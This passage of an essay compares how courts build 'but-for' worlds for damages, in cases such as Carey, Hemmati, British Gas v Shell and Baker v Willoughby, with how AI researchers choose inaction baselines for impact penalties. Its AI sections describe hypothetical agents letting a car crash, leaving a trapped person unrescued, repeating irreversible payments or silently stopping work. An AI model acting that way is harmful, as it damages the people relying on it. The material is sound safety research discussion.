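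The usual defence of the rule is that a court should not hold people to more than they promised, and the seller never promised 20 kilograms. Teng replies that this confuses whether the seller broke the contract with how much the buyer lost. The promise determines whether there was a breach, and delivering 10 kilograms would have kept it. Once the seller has delivered nothing, the court is asking how much the buyer would otherwise have had, which is 20 kilograms. Pratt thinks a principle must fill the gap, but he also criticises the rule, so his view does not commit him to this principle.

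Courts do not apply the rule to every contract that leaves room for choice. In *Durham Tees Valley Airport v Bmibaby* (2010), an airline had promised to operate two aircraft from the airport for ten years, but the contract did not specify the number of flights or passengers. The Court of Appeal asked how the airline would actually have performed the contract. Lawyers explain the difference by saying the airline had one obligation of uncertain content, whereas the apple seller has three alternative obligations. On this reasoning, a court would consider the evidence about crates if the seller had promised to deliver "some apples", but not if the seller had promised 10, 20 or 30 kilograms.

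This makes large sums depend on how a clause is worded. David McLauchlan, another critic Teng cites, finds the distinction too fine. Teng suggests keeping the minimum as a starting assumption, because people generally act in their own interests, and dropping it when there is proof otherwise. That would deal with the apples and spare the court a long inquiry where neither side has any evidence.

### Harm the defendant was free to do

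The contractual minimum spares defendants from paying for benefits they never promised. Defendants in other areas of law ask for a similar allowance for harm they could have done lawfully. Yelderman calls this privileged harm, borrowing the word "privileged" from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In one of Holmes's examples, a man may open a shop in a village that can support only one, even if he means to ruin the widow who already keeps a shop there. The necessary smoke in *Jenkins* was also privileged harm.

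The make-whole principle supports making an allowance for harm that the defendant would have caused lawfully. In the but-for world the defendant obeys the law but may still harm the claimant. If damages covered all of the harm, the claimant would end up better off than if the defendant had behaved properly. American courts often accept this reasoning. The leading case is *Carey v Piphus* (1978), about a pupil at a Chicago high school. The principal saw him smoking what looked like marijuana and suspended him without the procedure that the US Constitution requires. The Supreme Court held that if the school would have suspended him even after a proper hearing, he could not recover for the school days he had missed. He could still recover for any distress that the lack of a hearing had caused him, or a nominal sum if it had caused none.

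The Utah Supreme Court refused the same allowance three years later, in *Piacitelli v Southern Utah State College*. The college had dismissed an employee without following the procedure in his contract. The court ordered back pay for the period before the college substantially completed that procedure, even if it had good grounds for the dismissal from the start. The judges reasoned that otherwise an employer with good evidence could dismiss people immediately and delay the procedure "with impunity".

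Yelderman finds the pair of cases surprising because American lawyers value constitutional rights highly and are fairly relaxed about broken contracts, yet the person whose constitutional rights the state ignored is the one who may receive only a nominal sum. History supports Utah's position. For about three hundred years, an official who made a procedural mistake got no credit for what he could have done lawfully. If a sheriff properly seized someone's goods but sold them without the required valuation, he owed the owner their full value. Holmes thought this rule survived only through blind imitation of the past, and American courts seem to have abandoned it.

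Patent cases show how far defendants can take the allowance. Jazz Photo put new film into used disposable cameras that Fuji had patented, and resold them. At the time, this was lawful if the cameras had first been sold in the United States, but 90 per cent had first been sold abroad, so Jazz Photo was liable for infringement. On damages, it described a world in which it had bought only cameras first sold in the United States, and Fuji recovered nothing for lost profits.

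In another case, St Jude Medical bought a company that made heart defibrillators under a patent licence, and the purchase ended the licence. St Jude argued that if it had never bought the company, the licence would have continued and the patent owner would have lost the same sales. The patent owner objected that a defendant should be able to imagine a different product but not a different corporate structure. The judge let the argument go to the jury, which awarded no lost profits. This argument seems to deserve more suspicion than what the court allowed in *Carey*, because the purchase itself broke no law and St Jude was therefore changing more of the past than its wrong.

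Judges in England and Australia have made a similar allowance even when the harm was imprisonment. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Secretary had detained people under a secret and unlawful policy. As Teng describes the case, she would have detained them anyway under her published, lawful policy, so the secret policy caused them no loss of liberty that called for compensation. In *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020), an official board cancelled a convict's part-time detention and sent him to prison full-time without following the required procedure. The High Court of Australia accepted that this was false imprisonment. But the board had grounds for the decision, and Justice Edelman asked whether the man "would lawfully have been subject to the same imprisonment" without the unfair procedure. He would have been, and he received no compensatory damages.

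It is easy to slide from asking what a defendant would have done to asking what it could have done, as Wilde complains in *Rukhadze*. A school with the power to suspend a pupil for smoking might still let him off with a warning after hearing from him. If a court makes the allowance whenever the defendant had the power to do the same harm lawfully, it no longer asks what would have happened and instead uses a curated counterfactual that favours wrongdoers. *Carey*, read carefully, does not go that far, because the pupil loses his compensation only if the school would have suspended him.

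### Changing the law in the but-for world

The Home Secretary tried to extend the argument in *Hemmati* (2019). She had again detained people unlawfully, but this time no existing policy would have made the detention lawful. Her lawyers argued that if she had known of the problem, she would have changed the law and then detained the same people. The UK Supreme Court refused to consider this. It reasoned that detention needs a precise and accessible basis in law, and that people are entitled to know the rules so they can argue their case under them.

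One could reach the same result without relying on any policy, by pointing to what the Home Secretary did not know, but a case constructed by Teng suggests that her ignorance is not the reason for the rule. The argument is that she did not know the detention was unlawful, so a court that imagined her changing the law would also have to imagine her knowing this, and would be altering more than the wrong. In Teng's case, a minister is unsure of her powers, and an adviser tells her that she can either detain the claimant under the existing law, which is probably good enough, or make a new regulation first. She relies on the existing law, which turns out not to allow the detention. She would almost certainly have made the regulation otherwise, and nobody has to imagine her knowing anything new. *Hemmati* still appears to rule out her defence.

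Teng compares the minister to a losing chess player who changes the rules to win. People need to be able to act on the law as it stands. Another objection is that this defence is unequal, since only someone who can make law could use it, and private law otherwise tries to hold the state to the same principles as everyone else. Teng also imagines a minister who claims that she would have passed a law forbidding courts to use but-for worlds.

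These reasons do not undermine *Lumba*. The published policy in that case was in force when the Home Secretary detained the claimants, and they could have read it. In *Hemmati*, nobody had written the rule, so the claimants could not have read it. A court may therefore suppose that officials would have used the powers they had, but not that they would have given themselves new ones.

### Changing the contract

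A contract is a kind of law between its parties, and it may let one of them change its terms. *British Gas v Shell* (2020) shows how much can depend on whether a court allows for such a change in the but-for world. British Gas had to take a certain quantity of gas from Shell each day or pay for it anyway, and Shell had to maintain a reserve quantity. Under the contract's formula, a lower required reserve meant a lower daily quantity. Shell had the power to vary the required reserve but left it unchanged, and then failed to meet it, as was inevitable in the circumstances.

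British Gas argued that Shell should and would have lowered the required reserve. British Gas would then have had to take less gas at the contract price, which was well above the market price, and would have bought the rest more cheaply elsewhere. It put its loss at £61 million. Shell argued that the court should assume Shell had kept the reserve the contract required. British Gas would then have taken the same gas at the same price, and so had lost nothing.

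The Court of Appeal agreed with Shell. Lord Justice Males applied the rule from *Robinson v Harman*, that damages put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed, and took this to mean performance of the contract as it stood. He added that the court could not assume that Shell had varied the contract when it had not. Teng finds this point unconvincing on its own, since every but-for world contains things that did not happen. The decision also requires the court to imagine Shell doing something impossible.

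Teng offers a better defence. People pay for promises partly so that someone else will carry the risk of the promise being impossible to keep. A court that treats the promise as performed respects that division of risk. This explains why a defendant should not escape by saying that it would have weakened its promise, as defendants try to do in most of these cases. But British Gas was the claimant. Shell had broken the contract, yet it benefited when the contract was held fixed, and the risk it had taken on cost it nothing.

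The High Court of Australia seems to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Berry v CCL Secure* (2020). A company had used fraud to end a contract, and the court held that the company could try to prove it would have ended the contract lawfully without the fraud. On this reasoning, a wrongdoer does not have to compensate for loss it did not cause. Teng sees no meaningful difference between ending a contract and varying it, and concludes that the two decisions conflict. *The Golden Victory* sharpens the contrast because the House of Lords itself allowed a party in breach to rely on its right to cancel the charter once war broke out.

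The nature of the wrong may explain part of the difference. British Gas sued because Shell had broken a promise, so the obvious alternative was a world in which Shell kept it. In *Berry* the wrong was fraud, and a company can refrain from fraud and still end a contract. Marks uses the false Rolex to make the same point, that a court has to identify the wrong before it can imagine the world without it. But this does not explain *The Golden Victory*, which was also a claim for a broken promise, or why a court should ignore a power that the contract itself gave to Shell.

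### Why the courts disagree

Yelderman thinks courts contradict each other because they treat a policy question as a detail of the calculation. If a court subtracts the harm the defendant could have caused lawfully, damages work like a price, and the defendant pays only for the extra harm. If the court does not subtract it, damages work more like a penalty for acting unlawfully at all. Yelderman does not think either approach is right for every kind of wrong.

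On this account, *Carey* and *Piacitelli* could both be correct. People who sue over a breach of the US Constitution can sometimes recover punitive damages and their lawyers' fees, so public bodies already have reason to be careful, whereas an employer that ignores a contractual procedure faces neither. Yelderman admits that one could argue the reverse, that those extra remedies exist because breaches of the Constitution are more serious, and that the ordinary damages should therefore be stricter too. Utah's reason for its rule, that employers would otherwise skip the procedure, applies equally to schools that suspend pupils. The Utah judges noted that *Carey* was a constitutional case and theirs a contractual one, but never explained why that should matter.

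Some of the inconsistency arises simply because no party raised the point. In *Bigelow v RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), independent cinema owners proved that the big film distributors had conspired to keep new films for their own cinemas. The US Supreme Court restored an award of $120,000, which the competition statutes automatically tripled to $360,000. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that each distributor could lawfully have favoured its own cinemas without conspiring. That argument might have reduced the damages to nothing, but the distributors had not made it in either of their appeals, and the majority did not reply to it.

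The table sets out the main rules with the reason that judges or scholars have given for each.

| Rule for the but-for world | Example | Result | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant does what it would in fact have done | *Robbins v Bexley* | The council prunes harder than it had to | This is closest to the truth |
| The defendant's conduct changes as little as possible | Lord Leggatt's motorist | He drives at 30 mph, not 29 | The duty required no more |
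| The defendant gives the least the contract allowed | The apples | Damages for 10 kg, though 20 would have come | The seller promised no more |
| The defendant does the same harm lawfully | *Carey*, *Lumba*, *Lewis* | No compensation if the suspension or detention would have happened anyway | The wrong made no difference |
| The defendant gets no credit for lawful harm | *Piacitelli* | Back pay until the college completes the procedure | Employers would otherwise ignore procedures |
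| The law stays as it was | *Hemmati* | The Home Secretary cannot rely on a law she would have made | People must be able to know the law |
| The contract stays as it was | *British Gas v Shell* | The £61 million claim fails | Performance means performing the actual contract |
| The defendant may end the contract lawfully | *Berry* | The fraudulent company may try to prove it would have done so | Wrongdoers pay only for loss they cause |

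Some of these disputes are about facts. Better evidence could help the two sides agree on whether the school would have suspended the pupil after a hearing, or how hard the council would have pruned its trees. Other disputes are about policy, specifically whether a court should consider what would have happened at all. British Gas's claim would have failed even if Shell had admitted that it would have lowered the reserve, because the judges had excluded that fact from consideration. Likewise, nobody doubts that the apples would have come in a crate of 20 kilograms, or that Teng's minister would have made her regulation.

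Pratt would move the line between the two. He argues that no evidence can show how someone who broke a duty would have kept it. If he is right, even the court that imagined the council's pruning made a choice of principle and called it a finding of fact. His claim seems too strong for a council with a long record of heavy pruning. It is harder to dismiss for the three men in *Rukhadze*, who asked the judges to believe that, if they had been loyal, they would have resigned in good time and made the same profit.

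## What should count as doing nothing for an AI system?

Courts usually measure damages against what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully, whereas designers of impact penalties mostly try to use doing nothing as the baseline. Doing nothing is easy to define in a small test environment. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) give their agent six actions: moving in each of four directions, smashing any adjacent water vats, and a noop that leaves it where it is. But in the real world, as Victoria Krakovna told the podcast AXRP, "doing nothing is not so well defined".

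Suppose an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver on a winding road, and a passenger has a full cup of coffee. The agent turns too sharply and the coffee spills. Whether the spill adds to the penalty depends on what the car would have done in the world where the agent did nothing. Researchers have described that world in at least four ways.

### Four ways of doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They can then judge the AI against the future that would probably have followed a blocked signal. If the signal to the car had failed, the human would have gone on driving and the coffee would probably have stayed in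 the cup, so the spill counts as an effect of the agent.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if the AI failed to switch on, people would probably just try again. The baseline world would then contain the same AI, started slightly later, so comparing against it might miss most of what the AI does. They point to possible remedies but do not work them out. They also suggest sealing the AI off so that nobody can see whether it is running, because people may behave differently if they know it is.

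Most later work uses a baseline in which the agent is switched on but takes the noop at every step. Lindner and colleagues describe this as slightly different from never deploying the agent, since its mere presence can affect its surroundings. In the car example, the difference is large. The human has handed over the controls, so if the agent does nothing, nobody steers and the car leaves the road at the first bend. The coffee spills in that baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it when it drives.

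If the agent had started with the car parked, the noop would have left it parked and the coffee safe. But every mile of the journey would then count as a departure from the baseline. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that when an agent acts continuously, the actual world becomes less and less like one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. After a year of driving, the designer would be comparing today's traffic with the traffic in a world where the car had stayed parked all year.

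The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this drift because it replaces only the latest action. But in Krakovna and colleagues' winding road example, the car is already moving, so a noop at any point results in a crash, and the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee. They suggest that following the road would be a better default than the noop. This is the fourth way, a policy that the designer already knows to be safe.

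| What doing nothing means | If the agent took over from a human on the road | If the agent started with the car parked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever switched the agent on | The human keeps driving | The car stays parked, or a human drives it |
| The agent takes the noop from the start | The car leaves the road at the first bend | The car stays parked |
| The agent takes the noop in place of its latest action | The car leaves the road at the next bend | The car leaves the road at the next bend |
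| The agent follows the road | The car stays in its lane | The car stays in its lane |

A baseline that contains a crash can cause a worse problem than leaving the coffee out of the penalty. In an invented example, the deviation measure covers ten things the agent might do later, each worth 0.1. One needs the coffee and nine need a working car. Each step lasts long enough for an unsteered car to leave the road, and a crash rules out all ten. Relative reachability normally counts only losses compared with the baseline, while attainable utility also counts gains.

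| What the agent does at the bend | Stepwise noop, counting losses only | Stepwise noop, counting all changes | Following the road, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers smoothly | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Steers sharply and spills the coffee | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lets the car crash | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the penalty counts only losses, it is zero even for crashing, because no outcome is worse than the baseline crash. If it counts all changes, driving smoothly gets the highest penalty and crashing gets none. The ordinary reward may still lead the agent to drive safely, since a wrecked car never reaches its destination, but the agent would then be doing so despite the penalty.

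### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise inaction baseline also misses delayed harm, even when doing nothing is safe. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Just after the agent acts, the vase is whole both in the actual world and in the baseline, where the agent never moved it. At the next step, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both worlds. Because the vase is never broken in one world while whole in the other, the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

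Inaction rollouts deal with this by comparing simulated futures. After each action, a program simulates what would happen if the agent took only noops from then on, once starting from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compares the results.

| Simulated future | Now | One step later | Two steps later and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the actual state, with the vase on the belt | whole | whole | broken |
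| From the baseline state, with the vase left alone | whole | whole | whole |

The futures differ from the second step on, so the agent loses points as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. It does not lose points again at the next step, because both simulations then start with the vase on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues turn each simulated future into a single number, the rollout value:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k})$$

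V is the value of a state in the simulated future, by whatever standard the designer has chosen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Suppose that V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and that γ is 0.9. The future in which the vase stays put has a rollout value of 1, and the future with the vase on the belt has a value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19, so the penalty before scaling is 0.81. If the belt were longer and the vase took 20 steps to fall, the penalty would be only 0.12, even though the vase would still break. An earlier method by Alex Turner and others, who devised attainable utility, compares the two futures at one chosen step, which is simpler to compute but overlooks anything that happens later.

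Rollouts help only if the simulated future resembles what the agent will really do, and an agent seldom takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after takeoff, so it cannot prepare to land. A robot that could easily clear a ditch would be penalized for a fall that would not happen. The winding road example produces the opposite error. Whether the agent steers well or badly at this bend, in the rollout it then does nothing and crashes at the next one. The baseline future also ends in a crash, so the penalty hardly depends on how the agent steers.

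*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 forum post by Krakovna (Vika), describes another driving failure. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent must accelerate to get moving, after which the car keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent loses points whether or not it plans to brake. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent loses nothing more for doing it and would probably lose points for stopping. An agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shops likewise has no reason to go back and close it.

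If the baseline is inaction since the start, the car never moves and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake. Partly because of cases like this, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), although their earlier paper favoured the stepwise version. This works when the car starts from rest, but if the agent takes over a car already heading for the crossing, the pedestrian is killed in the baseline too.

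Lindner and colleagues propose that rollouts should follow a different policy, such as the agent's own. A robot that knows how to land would then land in the simulation, and a driver that was going to brake would brake. But training keeps changing the agent's policy, so the penalty for a given action would change with it. As Vika notes in the discussion below the post, the simulation would also have to model everything the agent might do, while inaction rollouts only have to model what follows from a noop.

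### Careful conduct as the default

A court would compare a driver who crashed on a bend with a careful driver, rather than treat the crash as the normal outcome. An AI designer could likewise use careful performance of the task as the baseline. Spilling coffee would then count toward the impact penalty, because a careful driver would not have spilled it. Hitting a pedestrian would also count, however the car came to be moving, but steering would not.

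Lindner and colleagues come close to this view. They hold that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Experts could design such a baseline for a particular task, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They say that designing safe baselines is still an unsolved problem for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving.

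A reader called adamShimi raised a similar point under Krakovna's post. The default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not, and adamShimi argued that the agent should depart from it only in the second case. Krakovna replied that a baseline is meant to describe "what happens by default", so that the agent is not penalized for things it did not cause. Saying what *should* happen usually requires judgements about the particular environment, which impact penalties are designed to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

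The 2020 paper takes the same position. On this view, if the default course of action turns out badly, the agent did not cause the bad outcome, so it is not a side effect. Krakovna compared doing nothing to never deploying the agent, in which case somebody's death in the meantime would not be part of the agent's impact on the world.

That comparison is convincing for an AI that nobody switched on, but it does not apply to one that is already driving. If the agent had never been deployed, the human would still have been at the wheel. The car is out of control in the noop world only because the agent took over and then did nothing. Calling the crash a default treats one of the agent's own effects as something that would have happened anyway. Krakovna's argument supports Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, and it supports the noop only where the two baselines are the same.

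A default can also affect what the agent has reason to do. The method in the 2020 paper rewards an agent for the future tasks it could still complete, but only up to what it could have completed by following the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does. They want this result because an agent with no task should leave things alone. But suppose such an agent takes over a moving car and its baseline policy is the noop. In the baseline the car crashes, and hardly any future task is possible from the wreck, so the agent scores about as well by letting go of the wheel as by keeping the car on the road.

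A gridworld experiment by Tong and colleagues shows the harm a bad default can do. In some layouts, a person is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them by smashing it. In one of these layouts, when the agent was trained only to reach a goal quickly, it freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes late in training, apparently because smashing the vat gave it a shortcut. When the researchers added a penalty for side effects, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so breaking the vat adds to the penalty and leaving them there does not.

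Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a separate reward for helping, based on how the agent would fare in the other's position, rather than by changing the baseline. The rescue rate rose to at least 99.5 per cent in all four layouts with a trapped person. This gives some support to Krakovna's division of labour, in which the baseline describes the default and the designer specifies elsewhere what ought to happen. However, the result comes from a tiny world with one kind of emergency, and the designers knew in advance what that emergency would be.

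Using careful performance as the default has its own problems. The designer must decide how fast a careful driver goes and how much room they leave, then make similar decisions for a warehouse or a kitchen. If the designer could write all that down, there might be little left for the agent to learn. The penalty would also ignore any harm that a careful driver does, much as the railway in *Jenkins* did not have to pay for the smoke that careful operation would have produced. Turner suggested a compromise: train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of the noop. With a crude driver that only stays on the road as the baseline, the penalty would count the spilled coffee, provided the crude driver would not have spilled it too.

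For a vehicle or a machine that needs constant control, even a crude safe policy seems better than the noop and worth the work of writing it. For a robot that can stop in the middle of a room without hurting anyone, the noop takes less work and is probably good enough. Krakovna said on AXRP that the choice of baseline was still an open question and that there may be no elegant answer.

### Agents that act through software

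Many agents built on language models act by calling software tools, which might send an email, book a meeting or pay a bill. The obvious noop for such an agent is to make no further calls. But the agent may have already sent a request and not yet received a response showing whether it worked.

Suppose an agent has told a bank to pay a £500 invoice and has received no reply, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the payment went through. The agent can wait, or send the request again and risk paying twice. If nobody had deployed the agent, a clerk would have paid the invoice once. The table gives the average difference, in pounds paid, between each choice and each baseline.

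| Baseline | Amount paid in the baseline | If the agent waits | If the agent sends again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop since the start | Nothing | £400 | £900 |
| Noop in place of the latest action | £500 or nothing, depending on the first request | £0 | £500 |
| Nobody switched the agent on | £500, by the clerk | £100 | £400 |
| Careful performance of the task | £500 | £100 | £400 |

All four baselines favour waiting here, but they differ if the first request probably failed. With only a 20 per cent chance that it worked, the clerk's baseline gives £400 for waiting and £100 for sending again, so it favours a second request. The stepwise baseline still gives £0 and £500, because sending again always moves £500 more than not sending again, whether it pays the bill for the first time or the second.

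Repeated requests are a problem for current agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a 2026 study by Li that tested frontier agents in cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. The agents repeated the action in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes. Li also found that idempotency keys, labels that let the receiving system recognise a request it has already handled, cut the rate of repetition from 28 per cent to 4 per cent. This remedy needs no baseline, because it makes the second request harmless.

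*Small agents* reviews work on tool-using agents, little of which appears to use an explicit baseline. Most of it relies on rules, permissions or tests. For example, one system blocks calls that are hard to reverse, and another grants each call only the access it needs. The AppWorld benchmark comes a little closer to using a baseline, because it checks the final state of a database for unintended changes.

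*Small agents* labels each tool according to whether it only computes something, reads data, changes data in a way that can be corrected, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or moving money. A program then replays the agent's calls and checks that the user confirmed any irreversible call, that the agent read data before changing it, and that the agent did not repeat any action that would have a further effect the second time.

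The paper compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had left out a particular call. Its program removes the call from the record, replays the rest, and checks whether the final state is the same. If it is, and no new errors appear, the call was unnecessary. This resembles replacing one action with a noop, except that the agent's later calls stay as they were. The paper uses the comparison to find wasted calls rather than to measure harm.

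Labels of this kind weaken Krakovna's objection to saying what ought to happen. People still have to supply judgement, but only as a few labels for each tool, and the same rule, "ask before doing anything irreversible", can apply to both a calendar and a shop. Training an agent to follow the rule everywhere is harder. In the experiments, agents that had not seen the labels learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and asked much less often when given new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

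None of the three rules covers a call that the agent fails to make, so an agent that does nothing passes all three and fails only on the separate score for completing tasks. This could matter a great deal once people rely on the agent. Suppose a clinic's staff stop reading the appointments inbox because an agent has answered it for a year, and one morning the agent stops answering. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent loses no points, because the messages go unanswered in the baseline too. With a baseline in which the agent was never switched on, it would lose points for every missed appointment, because the staff would still be reading the inbox.

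## What if something else would have caused the same harm?

People who have clearly done damage sometimes argue that something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Two people may each do enough, at the same moment, to cause all of it. One person may cause it just before an illness, a storm or another wrongdoer would have. Or the defendant may do something fairly minor, and the harm follows only because somebody else then decides to act. A court that asked only what would have happened without the wrong would excuse people whenever a second cause would have produced the same harm, and would hold them responsible for almost anything that others did afterwards. Courts avoid both results, and designers of impact penalties face both problems.

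### Two hunters

Teng uses a well-known hypothetical in which two hunters carelessly fire into a forest at the same moment and hit the same man, one in the head and the other in the heart. Either shot alone would have killed him. Hunter A can argue that the man would have died from Hunter B's shot anyway, and B can argue the same about A's. If a court accepted both arguments, neither hunter would owe anything, even though both had wronged the man.

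Courts reject both and hold the hunters jointly and severally liable, so the man's family can collect the full sum from either of them, but not twice. American law reaches the same result through a separate rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's statement of the law, treats each act as a cause if each would have been enough to cause the harm by itself.

The same problem can arise when many people each contribute a little. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch*, a 2021 insurance case about the pandemic, the UK Supreme Court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. Steel cites the case as authority that an act can be a cause even though the harm would have happened without it.

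### The shot leg and the diseased back

The second cause may also come later. In September 1964, Willoughby drove into a pedestrian, Baker, and seriously injured Baker's left leg, according to LawTeacher's *Baker v Willoughby* (2021). The trial judge found both men careless and put 75 per cent of the blame on Willoughby, according to a summary of the House of Lords' *Baker v Willoughby* (1969). Baker had to take lower-paid work. In November 1967, before the trial, he was sorting scrap metal when two men came in and demanded money. When he refused, they shot him in the injured leg, and surgeons had to amputate it.

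e-lawresources' *Baker v Willoughby [1970] AC 467* explains that Willoughby denied responsibility for any loss after the shooting because it had led to the removal of the injured leg. The House of Lords disagreed and made him keep paying as if the shooting had never happened. Lord Reid reasoned that the damages were for the earnings and ordinary life Baker had lost because of his bad leg, and losing the leg had restored neither.

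Lord Reid's reasoning would apply just as well to an illness, but twelve years later, in *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, the House of Lords refused to extend it that far. Jobling's employer negligently injured his back in 1973. In 1976, again before the trial, doctors found that he had an unrelated disease of the spinal cord, which would have stopped him working altogether. He recovered nothing for lost earnings after that point. The judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overrule the decision.

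Some invented figures show why the results differ. A man earns £30,000 a year until a careless driver injures him, and £20,000 after that. Later, a second event stops him working completely. If the second event is a shooting, the gunman owes only £20,000 a year, because the man could earn no more than that when he was shot.

| Second event | Does the driver's but-for world include it? | Driver pays each year | Gunman owes each year | Claimant should receive |
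|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | Yes | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Shooting | No, as in *Baker* | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Illness | Yes, as in *Jobling* | £0 | – | £0 |
| Illness | No | £10,000 | – | £10,000 |

If the driver could rely on the shooting, nobody would compensate the man for £10,000 a year of his loss. He would have earned £30,000 a year if nobody had wronged him, but the two wrongdoers together would owe him only £20,000. The illness creates no such gap, because a man whose spine was going to fail would have stopped earning whether or not anyone had injured him.

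Judges reduce awards for future earnings to allow for the "vicissitudes of life", meaning the chance that the claimant will suffer illness or some other ordinary misfortune. If the claimant has fallen ill by the time of the trial, they can use that fact instead of estimating the chance, much as Lord Macnaghten did with the price of coal. In *Dillon v Twin State Gas* (1932), an American court did the same with a misfortune that was only seconds away. A boy losing his balance on a New Hampshire bridge grabbed the defendant's live wire and died of the shock. The court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, his lost future was worth almost nothing, and if it would have crippled him, the damages should reflect what he could then have earned.

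### Why leave out other wrongs?

Steel's reason is that it would be unfair for a person to receive less compensation for being wronged twice than for being wronged once. Baker would have received less if Willoughby could have used the robbers' wrong to reduce what he owed. Jobling's illness doesn't raise this concern, because nobody would have owed him compensation for it.

Teng adds that odd results would follow if courts kept other wrongs in the but-for world. Someone who committed both wrongs could use the second to reduce what he owes for the first, then respond to a claim for the second by arguing that the claimant was already injured. And if the other wrong never took place because the defendant acted first, the defendant would benefit from a wrong for which the claimant can never sue anyone.

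The House of Lords rejected an argument of this kind in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002). After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces seized Kuwait Airways' aircraft and the Iraqi state gave them to Iraqi Airways, its own airline. Iraqi Airways argued that if it had not taken the aircraft, the state would probably have kept them, so Kuwait Airways would have been without them anyway. The claim was for conversion, the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own, and part of the court's reasoning was specific to that tort. Stolen goods often pass through several hands, and if each holder could avoid liability by pointing to the others, the owner might recover from none of them.

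Some lawyers build the exclusion of other wrongs into the make-whole principle, so that a court always imagines a world in which everybody behaves lawfully. Teng keeps it as a separate exception because the classic statements of the principle do not mention lawfulness, and because the reasons for excluding other wrongs differ from the reasons for asking what would have happened.

Steel has a more basic objection to changing the but-for world. People normally think the hunters should pay because they caused a loss. But if a court removes B's shot from the imagined world because it would be unfair for the family to get nothing, it first decides that the hunters should pay and then adjusts the definition of loss to fit. Steel calls this "reverse-engineering" and would rather admit that neither hunter caused a loss, in the usual sense, and that fairness justifies the damages anyway.

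The practical result is the same, but Steel is more candid about where the rule comes from. Steel's account also helps with a complaint that claimants might make. Suppose one pedestrian with an injured leg loses it when a robber attacks him, and another loses his when a driver who was taking every care hits him. Only the first keeps his damages against the person who originally injured him, which seems arbitrary if damages are about the condition of the leg. The difference makes more sense if the point is to stop wrongdoers from using each other's wrongs to avoid liability, because the careful driver is not a wrongdoer.

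### Damage that was already there

Courts do take an earlier wrong into account if its damage was already there when the defendant acted. In *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1962), a careless driver hit a Rolls-Royce that another careless driver had already damaged. The second driver did not have to pay for a respray, because the car had needed one before he hit it.

This fits with *Baker* better than it may seem, because the first wrongdoer goes on paying for the original damage and the second pays only for what he adds, so together they pay for all the damage once. The arrangement fails if the first driver has no money, since the owner then bears the cost of the respray even though two people negligently damaged the car. *Kuwait Airways* is harder to reconcile, because the state had already taken the aircraft when the airline wronged their owner. The special rules of conversion seem to account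 for the difference.

In *Davies v Bridgend*, the earlier damage did not result from anyone's legal wrong. Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant that lowers the value of land, had spread from council land onto Mr Davies's property. The district judge found that this had very probably happened by 2004, but that the council breached its duty to deal with the plant only from 2013 to 2018, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Davies (Respondent) v Bridgend County Borough Council (Appellant)*. Mr Davies sought damages because his land would be worth less even after the knotweed was treated. Hogan Lovells' *UK Supreme Court rules on the law of nuisance* reports that the sum in dispute was £5,000.

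The UK Supreme Court overturned Mr Davies's win in the Court of Appeal. The court's *Press Summary of Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024) explains that the knotweed had already reduced the value of the land before 2013. Even if the council had done everything it should have from that year on, Mr Davies would still have owned land with a history of knotweed.

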